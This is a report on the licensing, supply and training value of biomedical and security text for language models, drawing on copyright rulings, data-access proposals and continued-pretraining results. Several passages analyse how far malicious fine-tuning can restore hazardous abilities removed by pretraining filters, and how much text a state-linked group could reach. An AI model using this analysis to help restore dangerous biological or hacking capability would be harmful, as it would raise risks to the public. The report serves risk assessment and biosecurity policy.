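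In 2026, the archive changed how it distributes the text. Until then, users could download compressed packages of many articles, in separate folders for commercial and non-commercial use. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Changes to PMC Article Dataset Distribution Services Coming in 2026* (2026) announced in February that these packages would be removed. In March, the archive moved the old files to a new address so that anyone who had missed the notice would find out when their software failed. It deleted the files in the week of 24 August.

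Each article is now stored as its own set of files on Amazon's cloud, free to download without a login. According to *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services*, the licence is now listed in each article's metadata instead of the folder name, so a group that wants only commercially usable text has to check each article or search by licence first. The archive also deletes withdrawn versions without notice, so two groups that download the subset a month apart may get slightly different corpora. The change has not reduced the amount of text available, but it is now more important to record the download date.

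Europe PMC is a partial mirror for European users. Stühmer (2026) asked on its developer forum, in *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)*, which bulk downloads allowed mining, and was told that all of them did. But the reply mentions only CC BY and CC0 and leaves users responsible for complying with copyright, so a careful group would still check individual licences.

### Preprints and OpenAlex

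bioRxiv (2020) offers its full text in bulk for text and data mining from a dedicated store on Amazon's cloud, on the principle that free access should extend to machines. The downloader pays the transfer costs. Authors keep their copyright and choose among several Creative Commons licences or no reuse at all, but Infra Finder's *bioRxiv* records that everyone who posts there explicitly consents to text mining, "e.g., by search engines or researchers". Whether that consent covers training a commercial language model is unclear.

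The licence choice matters mostly to a group that wants to republish the text. In an early count, Himmelstein found that authors had reserved all rights in 29.8% of bioRxiv preprints, though the share may have changed since. bioRxiv (2026) lets authors loosen the licence on a recent preprint but not tighten it, partly because copies under the old licence are already on the internet. Such copies include *BiorXiv Pdf*, a collection of more than 100,000 files that a third party posted for training models, with a request that users respect each paper's licence. arXiv also allows bulk downloading and, according to its *Bulk Access Overview*, requires no signed agreement from commercial projects.

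OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, has the largest store of papers with published download terms. Its *Full-text PDFs* describes about 60 million PDF files, 43 million of which OpenAlex has also converted to structured text. At 7,500 tokens a paper, the average for peS2o, the converted papers would hold about 320 billion tokens across all subjects and languages. If a third of those are biomedical, that is over 100 billion tokens, though many would duplicate text in PubMed Central.

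Users with a free account can download about 1,000 files a day from OpenAlex's store, so copying all of it would take 164 years. They can also arrange direct access and copy everything in one or two weeks. However, OpenAlex grants no rights to the papers, and some aren't open access.

### Subscriptions, protocols and security sites

Paywalled text is available for mining mostly by contract. According to Berkeley Lab's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the American Chemical Society will supply full articles for local analysis, with no limit on volume, to researchers who sign an agreement and specify what they want. WashU Libraries warn that most providers allow only non-commercial research, and that a researcher who breaks the terms may cause the whole library to lose access. These contracts suit academic projects better than companies that want to sell the resulting model.

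Most laboratory protocols are behind paywalls. SpringerProtocols, *Nature Protocols* and JoVE sell most of their content by subscription, and together they account for about 450 million of the estimated 520 million protocol tokens. protocols.io publishes its public protocols under CC BY, but they total only about 35 million tokens. Patents are a larger and more open source. US patent text is in the public domain, and the middle estimate for patents in the life sciences and chemistry is 22 billion tokens.

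In security, the official vulnerability records have the most generous terms. MITRE lets anyone copy and adapt the CVE list if they keep its copyright notice, and NIST's additions are US government work, which has no copyright in the United States. Anyone may copy the internet's technical standards in full but generally may not publish altered versions. Exploit archives, write-ups and company reports are usually free to read, but the individual authors or companies own them, and many are published without a licence, so their owners keep full copyright by default.

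### Why published corpora are smaller

Kandpal and colleagues left non-commercial and no-derivatives text out of the Common Pile because they followed the Open Definition, which requires permission to use, modify and share a work "for any purpose". Non-commercial licences forbid some purposes. No-derivatives licences forbid modification, and compilers modify text whenever they strip markup or merge documents. It is unsettled whether a trained model is itself an adaptation of its training text, but users of the Common Pile don't have to decide this because the dataset excludes both kinds of licence.

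Kandpal and colleagues also distrusted many of the open licences they found. One problem is "licence laundering", in which someone reposts a work they don't own under an open licence. They excluded OpenAlex because its licence information was unreliable. When they searched web crawls for pages with a Creative Commons marker, they checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only 537. On the others, the marker might apply only to a photograph, for example.

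An open licence on a dataset may not cover the texts in it. FineWeb, the source of most of the security web text, has an open licence that covers the collection as a compilation. Individual pages remain under their writers' copyright, so a security corpus filtered from FineWeb isn't openly licensed text.

Some teams train on text that they won't publish. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that their curated security sets may include copyrighted tutorials, educational sites and news articles. They used this material for non-commercial research and promised to leave it out of any public release unless the owners agreed. A research exception might cover the private copies made for training, but publishing the corpus would distribute other people's work to everyone. Copyright complaints have already forced takedowns of the Pile. A published corpus can therefore be smaller than the one that trained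 the model, in which case anyone who measures the download will underestimate how much text the team had.

### Copyright rulings on training

US copyright law has no specific rule for training language models. Developers rely on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, describes training on copyrighted text as legally contested, and the courts had not settled the question by late 2026.

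*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 article in The Rio Times, reports that in June 2025 two California judges found AI companies' copying of books for training to be fair use, although one of them said such copying will often be illegal. That judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors who sued produced little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The other judge accepted Anthropic's training as fair use but not its permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

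Under the settlement, a company paid for how it obtained its text, not for training on it. A million pirated journal articles would cost $3 billion at the same rate, but the real liability would probably be lower. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time to qualify for large fixed damages, and most journal articles probably aren't registered in time.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw when it trained a competing search tool on them. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a developer may train a language model on copyrighted papers. A firm that trained a medical search service on a publisher's paid summaries would be much closer to ROSS's position. Combined suits by authors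 and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, published by Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors.

European Union law gives clearer permission for text and data mining. According to ERCIM News, a 2019 directive allows it for non-commercial scientific research, and for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out. Either exception may permit mining that a Creative Commons licence would not. A European university could therefore have a firmer right than an American company to train on the same articles licensed for non-commercial use.

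### Crawler blocking

Website owners can also try to keep crawlers out, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore it. Kandpal and colleagues cite a study that found a sharp rise in sites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. It also found that many sites' robots.txt files disagreed with their terms of service, which makes it hard for even crawler operators who want to comply to tell what a site's owner wants.

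Scraping is a particular problem for scholarly repositories because they exist to give text away. Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* (2025) concludes that an open repository permits AI training unless it sets up strong barriers, and that companies are very likely using such text already. It also quotes a report that some open-source software projects get as much as 97% of their traffic from AI companies' bots. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory warns that such bots are overwhelming open access repositories worldwide and may force institutions to choose between protecting their servers and staying open.

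Bot traffic increased in 2025 at Érudit, a Canadian platform for scholarly journals. Cormier and Terrat (2026), in *The Bot challenge and AI opportunities at Érudit*, report that bot operators use sophisticated methods to avoid detection, so the platform has to identify bots automatically, as email providers do with spam. The traffic strains its servers and distorts its readership figures, so Érudit has to separate machine visits from human ones. Any automatic filter will make mistakes, and some will probably block human readers or researchers with legitimate mining projects.

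Blocking crawlers limits future text more than it removes existing text. FineWeb draws on snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, so a security blog that blocked crawlers in 2025 may still be in it. New material is harder to collect. Stack Exchange stopped posting copies of its content to the Internet Archive in July 2024 and now provides them site by site to logged-in users. Kandpal and colleagues found that the new copies lacked many questions in the old ones and had to combine the two.

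PubMed Central's free cloud files probably reduce the pressure from scrapers on its website, because they provide the same text as a clean download. Small repositories may not have the staff to offer this. Their text is likely to become harder for everyone to obtain, and groups that disguise their crawlers will lose the least access.

### Proposals to control hazardous biological data

Copyright applies to papers regardless of how dangerous their contents are, so a virology paper under CC BY is available to anyone, while a harmless review in a subscription journal may not be. Several proposals would therefore restrict biological data according to risk.

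The most detailed proposal for controlling access to biological data is *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). It sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each level adds controls to those below it. The proposal grew out of a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, and followed a call, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, to prevent misuse of AI systems trained on biological data. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, the controls would leave most biological data open and apply only to new virology data, above all measurements that connect a pathogen's genetic makeup to traits such as transmissibility.

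The case for the proposal rests on evidence that missing data weakens models. ESM3, a protein model, performed substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its developers trained it without viral proteins, and the genome model Evo 2 showed a similar loss. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute found such filtering effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026). If someone who has the missing data can undo the filtering by fine-tuning on it, controlling access to the data becomes more important.

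Other proposals would control the tools or reorganise the data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sorts tools by risk and varies the checks on users to match, from none to project-level documentation and institutional oversight. Developers could also offer a risky model as an online service without releasing its weights. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026), Judd proposes replacing US federal agencies' incompatible data agreements with a single tiered framework. The plan would also link scattered government datasets so that approved users could combine them more easily.

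One objection in the Virginia commentary is that promotion committees took years to recognise open-source software as a contribution, and most still wouldn't give comparable credit for a model behind access checks. A laboratory would also have to pay to run those checks for years. Supporters of the proposals can reply that the US health programme All of Us and Britain's OpenSAFELY already let approved researchers analyse sensitive patient data under controls. But those are large programmes with dedicated funding, and a small laboratory would need someone else to host its data.

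Outbreaks are a harder problem for access controls. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same commentator asks what would have happened under them in January 2020, when scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus before most governments had begun an emergency response. Vaccine designers were using early data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of that work would probably have fallen under the strictest levels. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this and recommend expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, perhaps before the panel had met. A rule that automatically lifts restrictions for a new outbreak would answer the objection better, but it would release the data when it might also be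 most useful to an attacker.

These controls wouldn't noticeably reduce the token counts above, because they cover narrow sets of measurements, mostly new ones, and don't withdraw papers already in circulation. A few restricted datasets could still matter more for a specialised biological model than billions of tokens of ordinary literature.

### What binds different groups

The restrictions affect a company that publishes its training data, a laboratory that keeps its data private and a group working for a state very differently. The last row below gives rough totals for biomedical abstracts, articles and preprints. It excludes patents, which all three can use.

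| | Company that publishes its data | Laboratory that keeps its data | State-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Needs open licences for a safe release | Can rely on fair use or research exceptions, with some risk | Little practical effect |
| Publishers' contracts | Rarely allow republication | Often allow non-commercial research | Matter only if it wants to keep its access |
| Crawler blocking | Must usually comply to protect its reputation | Much the same, with less scrutiny | An engineering problem |
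| Controls on hazardous data | Would bind it | Would bind it, with access for approved projects | Might delay it, unless it produces its own data |
| Text within reach | About 42 billion tokens | About 78 billion tokens | 230 to 280 billion tokens |

The company's total combines the openly licensed articles in PubMed Central with the middle estimate for papers found only in peS2o. It leaves out PubMed's abstracts, which are free to download but may be under copyright. The laboratory can use everything in the middle estimate of the literature. The state-linked group's total adds the rest of PubMed Central and the 17 million publications outside it, assuming the group can get the full text of them all through subscriptions, purchases or pirated copies. This is an extreme case. In practice, the group would miss some papers, and others would be too short or badly scanned to be useful.

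Keeping its training data secret only partly protects a company, because a court can order it to disclose what it trained on. If the company publishes the data, any rights holder can search it for their own work without going to court.

The gap is wider in security. Vulnerability records, US government publications, weakness catalogues and Wikipedia articles supply only a little over 100 million openly licensed tokens, about 1% of the middle estimate of 12.5 billion. A company that insisted on open licences would have almost no security text to train on. But Yu et al. and Suryanto et al. both released text filtered from FineWeb, so they evidently considered the legal risk acceptable.

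Terms of use are at most an inconvenience to a state-linked group. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that similarly concludes that, for weapons, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter. A lone attacker also has less money and computing power, so access controls are most likely to work against the people who could make the least use of a large corpus.

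## How much of the text is new to the model, and what finished runs gained

A recent base model was probably already trained on most of the public biomedical and security text counted so far. Training such models further on English text mostly raised their average test scores by one to four percentage points, and most of the gain often came from one or two tests. Two seven-billion-parameter models gained more, about six points, from training on German medical text.

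### Why familiar text adds little

Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that became RedSage, was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. The middle estimate for biomedical abstracts, articles and preprints, 78 billion tokens, is 0.2% of that, and the middle estimate for security text, 12.5 billion, is 0.03%. Alibaba could have included all of this text without noticeably lengthening the run.

Training on text that a model has already learned adds little because each step changes the model in proportion to its error. When the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. That strength is 0.95 for a token at 5%, but only 0.01 for a token at 99%, as in a passage the model can nearly recite.

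The overlap in documents is only a rough guide to how much a model can still learn. A common drug's main effect appears in thousands of papers, so a model can learn it without training on most of them. A result that appears in only one paper may leave hardly any trace after a single pass among trillions of tokens, and a second pass could still help. New papers also repeat a lot, since introductions and methods sections mostly restate earlier work.

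### How to test for overlap

Training-data records, where they exist, are the best evidence of which text a model has already seen. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and the first training stage of OLMo 2 included the scientific papers in peS2o. Anyone planning to train OLMo 2 further on biomedical papers can match identifiers to find which of those papers are already in peS2o.

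Alibaba and Meta keep their training data secret, so dates are the only firm evidence of which text is new to their models. A model can't have been trained on anything published after its release. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and the web text that Suryanto and colleagues added to it came from snapshots taken up to December 2024. Nearly all of that text was online in time for Alibaba to use it.

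A tester can also compare the model's loss on documents from before and after its cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The documents should be of the same kind, such as PubMed abstracts. A higher loss on the later ones suggests that the model learned something specific from the earlier ones. But writing changes over time as well. New drugs and topics make later abstracts harder to predict, while the growing share written with help from language models probably makes them easier. A second model whose cutoff falls after both periods can correct for this. If A is the model under test, B is the second model and *L* is the loss per byte (which avoids differences between tokenizers), then the effect of familiarity is roughly

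(*L*(A, later) − *L*(A, earlier)) − (*L*(B, later) − *L*(B, earlier)).

Suppose A's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and B's from 0.49 to 0.50. Familiarity then accounts for 0.02 of A's 0.03 rise. A result near zero could mean that the model was never trained on the earlier documents, or that it was trained on them but retained little.

Gains per token are easier to measure, since a team only has to test the model at intervals during training. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this with eight Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained them on German medical web pages, from a corpus of 9.5 billion tokens, and tested 18 checkpoints of each. To each model's scores they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off,

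gain = *G* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)),

where *t* is the number of tokens so far, *G* is the final gain and *τ* sets the speed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 3.5 billion tokens. On such a curve, the next 3.5 billion tokens add another 9% and all later text adds the last 1%.

That median probably makes the plateau look sharper than it is, because Doll and colleagues left out two of the eight models, and the scores of those two didn't clearly level off. A plateau can also have causes other than familiar text. A small model may have little room for more facts, and trainers usually make smaller updates to the model as a run proceeds.

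The same experiment shows a risk in judging a run too early. When another model compared the trained models' free-form answers with those of the originals, its preference for the trained ones reached 90% of its final level after 1.7 billion tokens. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement improved first, while factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training. The models therefore learned the style of German medical writing before they gained much more medical knowledge. The difference in speed is uncertain, because only six models could be compared and the result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

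### How much new text appears each year

Text published after the base model's cutoff is certain to be new to it, and biomedicine produces a fair amount. PubMed added 1,567,478 records in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the National Library of Medicine, down from a peak of 1,733,089 in 2021. It held 36.6 million records at the end of the 2023 fiscal year and 40.5 million on 3 May 2026, when Chang and colleagues downloaded it. It therefore grew by about 1.5 million records a year over that period, close to the 2023 rate.

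About 86% of recent records have an abstract, which makes 1.3 million new abstracts a year. Full articles supply far more text. PubMed Central's open access subset grew from about 2.75 million articles in December 2020 to 7.13 million in January 2026, or by roughly 860,000 a year. Some of the added articles were older ones that the archive added late. The table's estimates are based on a guess that these were a quarter of the additions, and they use the same lengths as the earlier estimates.

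| New text each year | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open access articles | 650,000 | 6.2 billion |
| Abstracts of other papers | 640,000 | 0.2 billion |
| Preprints without a counted journal version | 32,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Total | | 6.7 billion |

If none of the growth came from older articles, the total would be 8.7 billion tokens. At 6.7 billion a year, about 11 billion tokens of biomedical text have appeared since Alibaba released Qwen3. That is about a seventh of the 78 billion in the middle estimate and nearly four times what BioMistral's developers used. The count restarts with each new base model, because its developer can include everything published up to the new cutoff.

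Security produces less new text. The vulnerability records added in 2026, up to 5 December, come to about 19 million tokens. The middle estimate for security web pages is 12 billion tokens from snapshots spanning eleven and a half years, or about one billion a year on average. The current rate is probably higher, because Suryanto and colleagues found that security pages made up a steadily larger share of the web over that period. New vulnerability records are more likely than most new text to contain facts the model couldn't have inferred, such as which version of a product has which flaw, but these facts go out of date quickly once users install the fix.

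### What security models gained

Suryanto and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base and three further-trained versions on nine sets of security questions. Two sets account for most of the differences. CTI-RCM asks the model to match a vulnerability to its type of weakness, and KCV tests knowledge of published vulnerabilities. The table separates these two from the rest.

| Version | Added tokens | Mean of all nine | CTI-RCM and KCV | Other seven |
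|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 80.81 | 69.3 | 84.1 |
| After the filtered web corpus | 11.7 billion | 82.66 | 74.5 | 85.0 |
| After the curated set alone | 0.15 or 0.85 billion | 84.45 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| After both | 12.6 billion | 84.56 | 82.8 | 85.1 |

On the other seven sets, every version gained about one point, whichever text it was trained on. The model trained on the web pages and then the curated set finished only 0.11 points ahead of the one trained on the curated set alone.

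The size of the curated set in the third row is uncertain. The team called its 150 million categorised tokens Seed and the other 700 million Dump, and described the third version as "Seed only". But they also described the fourth version as the web corpus followed by Seed, while according to their appendix the last stage of that run used Seed and Dump together. The reported training times support the appendix. The web corpus took about 100 hours, or 117 million tokens an hour, and the last stage took about 10 hours, far too long for 150 million tokens at that rate. So the team sometimes used "Seed" to mean both collections, and the third version may have been trained on Dump as well.

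This matters because the Dump contains the vulnerability records, and such records often name the type of weakness, which is the answer required in CTI-RCM. If the third version was trained on them, some of its 15-point gain on that test could come from exposure to the answers. The team describes a check for leaked questions, but it covers only overlap between the team's own benchmark and its later conversation data. Even without the Dump, Seed includes the catalogue of weaknesses from which the answers come.

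Part of the ten-point gain on KCV probably came from better answer formatting. Alibaba's chat version of the same model scored 87.42 on KCV without any of this added text, against 75.05 for the base model. The base model's score therefore probably understates what it had already learned, because it had trouble giving answers in the expected form. Almost any further training on well-organised text might improve that.

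Stronger evidence of familiarity comes from the team's own benchmark. A language model generated its 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the Seed text, yet training Qwen on that same text raised accuracy only from 84.24% to 85.21%. With so many questions, sampling error is about 0.3 points, so the gain is real but small. Either Qwen had already learned most of this material, or it learned little from a single pass. The second explanation is plausible too, because the team used a learning rate (the size of each training step) about 25 times smaller than the peak rate in Touchent and colleagues' biomedical runs.

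Foundation-Sec-8B was built by training an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, on another 5.1 billion tokens. It averaged 76.90 on the same nine tests, against 75.44 for its base. CTI-RCM accounted for nearly three quarters of that gain, and the average gain on the other eight tests was 0.4 points. In Cisco's own tests, Kassianik and colleagues also found the largest gain on CTI-RCM, at nine points. Scores rose four points on another threat-intelligence test, did not change on a third test and fell about one point on a fourth. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell by 2.4 points. The RedSage base models also lost between 1.3 and 1.6 points on average across general tests, even though the web corpus included replay text.

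On these tests, choosing a better base model helped more than adding security text. Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model with no extra security training, scored 5.4 points above Llama 3.1-8B and 3.9 points above Foundation-Sec-8B, which is Llama 3.1-8B trained on a further five billion tokens of security text.

PRIMUS reported an apparently much larger improvement of 15.88%. This is the relative increase in a sum of seven test scores, from 2.29 to 2.66. Half of the increase came from a smaller average error in predicting vulnerabilities' severity scores, which the sum counts as a negative number. Accuracy on the four ordinary multiple-choice tests rose by only 0.4 to 2.6 points. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of their corpora, and the web text produced a larger improvement (11.53%) than the curated set (2.10%). In RedSage, the curated text did better. A few tests on vulnerabilities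 determine both results, so neither supports a general rule about curated text.

The way a test is given can affect a model's score more than the text it was trained on. On SecEval, a set of about 2,000 multiple-choice security questions, Yu and colleagues' PRIMUS model scored 0.4 points higher than the Llama model it came from when given five worked examples before each question. When Suryanto and colleagues tested the same two models without examples, the difference was 25.8 points. On KCV, also without examples, PRIMUS scored 17.8 points lower than the Llama model. Differences that large almost certainly reflect how well each model follows the answer format.

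The RedSage chat model beats Alibaba's chat model by 5.59 points on the nine tests, but the two had different instruction training as well as different text. The published comparison doesn't include a version of Qwen3-8B-Base given RedSage's instruction training without the security text, which would have shown how much the text contributed.

Other kinds of training can teach a model more about security than the small multiple-choice gains from additional raw text suggest. *MiST* (2026) argues that synthetic text built from a small expert-checked corpus can work better than more raw security text. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained a model with 397 billion parameters on recorded attempts at security tasks instead of documents, and the share of tasks it completed on a practical test rose from 29.6% to 58.1%.

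### What biomedical models gained

For Biomed-Enriched, Touchent and colleagues tested whether choosing better text reduces the amount of training needed. They labelled paragraphs from PubMed Central by topic, type and educational value, then trained seven versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 33.6 billion tokens each. Training on plain articles raised the average score on nine medical tests from 59.09 to 60.41. The best mixture left out low-value paragraphs, repeated clinical and French articles, and put a label before each paragraph. It reached 61.08 and matched the final score from plain articles after 11 billion tokens, about a third of the total.

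The saving may be real, but the gain it applies to is very small. More than half of the improvement from plain articles came from one test, college medicine, where the trained model answered 11 more of the 173 questions correctly. Sampling error on the nine-test average is about one point, although comparing models on the same questions reduces it somewhat. The best mixture leads by 0.67 points, but each version was run only once, so the order could change with another run.

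The design also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. Touchent and colleagues started from a checkpoint partway through OLMo 2's training and gradually lowered the learning rate, which by itself usually improves a model. The published comparison doesn't include a run that lowered it in the same way on general text, which would have shown how much the biomedical articles contributed. Some of the articles were also not new to the model, because its earlier training data included many scientific papers from peS2o.

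Changing the mixture of articles affected individual test scores more than it raised the average. Repeating articles that were mostly clinical ten times raised accuracy on the professional medicine test by four points compared with training on the unmodified articles, but the nine-test average fell to 58.70, slightly below the starting model's average. Repeating articles that contained French raised accuracy on a French medical exam from 38.3% to 40.5%. French is scarce in PubMed Central, and probably in the base model's training text too.

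Earlier projects also gained little. Meditron-70B, which Swiss researchers trained on 46 billion tokens, scored an average of 1.8 points higher than its base model. In Touchent and colleagues' comparison, a newer general model from Meta with eight billion parameters scored 69.90, against 64.49 for Meditron-70B. In medicine, as in security, moving to a newer base model helped more than training on tens of billions of tokens of specialist text. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) even found that three medical models, including BioMistral and Meditron, did worse than their general counterparts at judging how well papers report clinical trials, although their training text was largely similar papers.

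The larger gains in German suggest that rarer text helps more. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three models for two passes over the same German medical pages and tested them on four German exams.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 5.8 |
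| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 1.6 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gains for the two small models are probably real, but the large model's gain could be due to chance. The large model also had fewer errors to correct, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because training removed about 13–14% of the small models' errors and only 6% of the large model's. The large model had probably learned more German medicine in pretraining, though results from one large model aren't enough to separate the effect of its size from that of its original training text.

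Some of the improvement may be in the model's German rather than its medical knowledge. To check, Doll and colleagues also trained on unfiltered German web text, and they report that the medical corpus had a benefit of its own. Few other teams ran such a comparison. The pattern agrees with a 2020 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that further training helps most when the new text is very different from the model's earlier training data. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) restates that finding. English biomedical papers were that different in 2020, but they are much less so now that base models are trained on trillions of tokens.

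Results on newer models are similar. In the study of eight Qwen models, the judge's preference score, where 0.5 means no difference from the original model, levelled off between 0.61 and 0.70 for the Qwen2.5 generation and between 0.53 and 0.64 for Qwen3. The largest Qwen3 model finished slightly below its starting point. On HealthBench, which marks free-form answers against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models ended with higher scores than their originals. Doll and colleagues caution that Qwen's undisclosed training data may overlap with the exam questions too, which would raise the starting scores and leave less room for improvement.

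The best-controlled recent comparison, *Beyond Captions*, used images as well as text. It compared continued pretraining on raw articles and figures from PubMed Central with continued pretraining on a version reorganised so that each figure appeared with the passages explaining it. A control skipped continued pretraining and had only the instruction training. The reorganised version beat the raw one in every comparison, for models with two and four billion parameters. But it clearly beat the control in only one of four comparisons, the four-billion-parameter model on medical tests. The raw articles therefore probably added little or nothing beyond the instruction training.

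All these results come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most have about eight billion. The newest open-weight models are far larger and have probably retained more of the same public literature. Training them on it again would most likely help less, though they may learn more from each rare document in the training data. Nobody seems to have published a controlled run at that size.

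### When developers remove hazardous text

The gains above are small because the base models had already been trained on similar text. If a developer filtered hazardous material out of pretraining, that material is new to the model even if it has been public for years. The gains from training an ordinary base model on security or biology text are therefore a poor estimate of what a filtered model would gain from the text it is missing.

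Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtered model still scored 48 points above its predecessor, which had scored 33%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the removed text, probably better programming and reasoning. On this evidence, filtering removes a modest part of a capable model's hacking ability, and training on the removed text could restore only a modest part. One test can't show whether the same holds for other security tasks.

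Biology may differ, because more of its hazardous knowledge consists of specific facts and measurements that a model can't work out from general skill. The losses of ESM3 and Evo 2 on virus-related tasks fit this. The evidence for language models conflicts. Filtering held up well in the experiment that the *Singapore Consensus* cites, but not in the test on gpt-oss that Casper and colleagues mention.

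Differences in the filters could explain part of the conflict. A filter for obviously dangerous documents leaves in textbooks, reviews and ordinary papers, which may contain much of the same knowledge in pieces. A broader filter removes more of that knowledge but also removes harmless medicine and biology, which weakens the model. Newer models may also be able to reconstruct more from what remains because they have better general ability.

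Counting all public biomedical or security text is of little use for judging a model whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous text. That text is probably a tiny fraction of the total, so a shortage in the field as a whole wouldn't show that the model is safe. A few hazardous documents could matter more than billions of tokens of text the model has already seen. Outsiders can't count the removed text either, because developers rarely publish exactly what they removed, for good reason. The *Singapore Consensus* recommendation to include malicious fine-tuning in a worst-case assessment is therefore especially important for these models. The developer can best measure the effect of such fine-tuning, since it can compare filtered and unfiltered versions before releasing either.

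Filtering also protects only the model it is applied to. Someone who wants the missing abilities can start from a similarly capable open-weight model whose developer left the text in. The overall reduction in risk therefore depends on how much weaker the best unfiltered open-weight model is than the filtered one.

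## Repeating, mixing and rewriting scarce text

A group with more computing power than its supply of text can use can show the model the same documents several times, mix them with general text, or have another model rewrite them. In recent experiments, the best number of passes was three or four for medical text that made up a sizeable part of the training data, and 15 to 20 for much smaller collections spread thinly through general text. Rewriting can make a corpus hundreds of times larger. It adds few new facts, but it can help a model learn the ones already there.

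Nearly all the measurements come from small models trained from scratch. In continued pretraining, the base model has probably already been trained on much of the corpus, so the first new pass over a text may be its second or third overall. For such text, the figures below are more likely to be too high than too low.

### What a repeated token is worth

In the 2023 study that found four passes nearly as good as new text, Muennighoff and colleagues also found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none beyond about 40, according to Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate the 2023 formula as

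effective tokens = *U* × [1 + *R\** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**))],

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R\** sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. However long the run, the effective tokens never exceed *U* × (1 + *R\**).

Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to one billion parameters on web text for up to 16 passes. They fitted *R\** = 7.75 with the usual amount of weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step, and 13.97 with ten times as much. The table applies both values.

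| Passes over the text | Worth in passes of new text, *R\** = 7.75 | The same, *R\** = 13.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

Four passes over the 78 billion tokens in the middle biomedical estimate would equal 270 to 290 billion tokens of new text for a model that had not been trained on any of it before. Forty passes over a corpus of 10 billion tokens would use 400 billion training tokens but equal only 87 to 141 billion new tokens.

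The formula has a serious flaw. It never predicts that another pass over the text will raise the loss, but in practice loss on unseen text eventually rises as the model overfits. With the usual weight decay, the formula explained only 58% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated text.

### When another pass does harm

Lovelace and colleagues kept repeated tokens at full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, their law is

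loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^β + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and the other letters, apart from *U* and *R*, are fitted constants. The first term is a floor that no model can get below, the second is the cost of a small model, and the third is the cost of limited data. The last term grows with every extra pass and with the size of the model relative to the text. This version explained 95% of the variation among the runs that repeated text. A version with separate powers for *R*, *N* and *U* explained 99%.

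With the constants fitted for the more detailed version, a model of 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens gives these values.

| Passes | Cost of limited data | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

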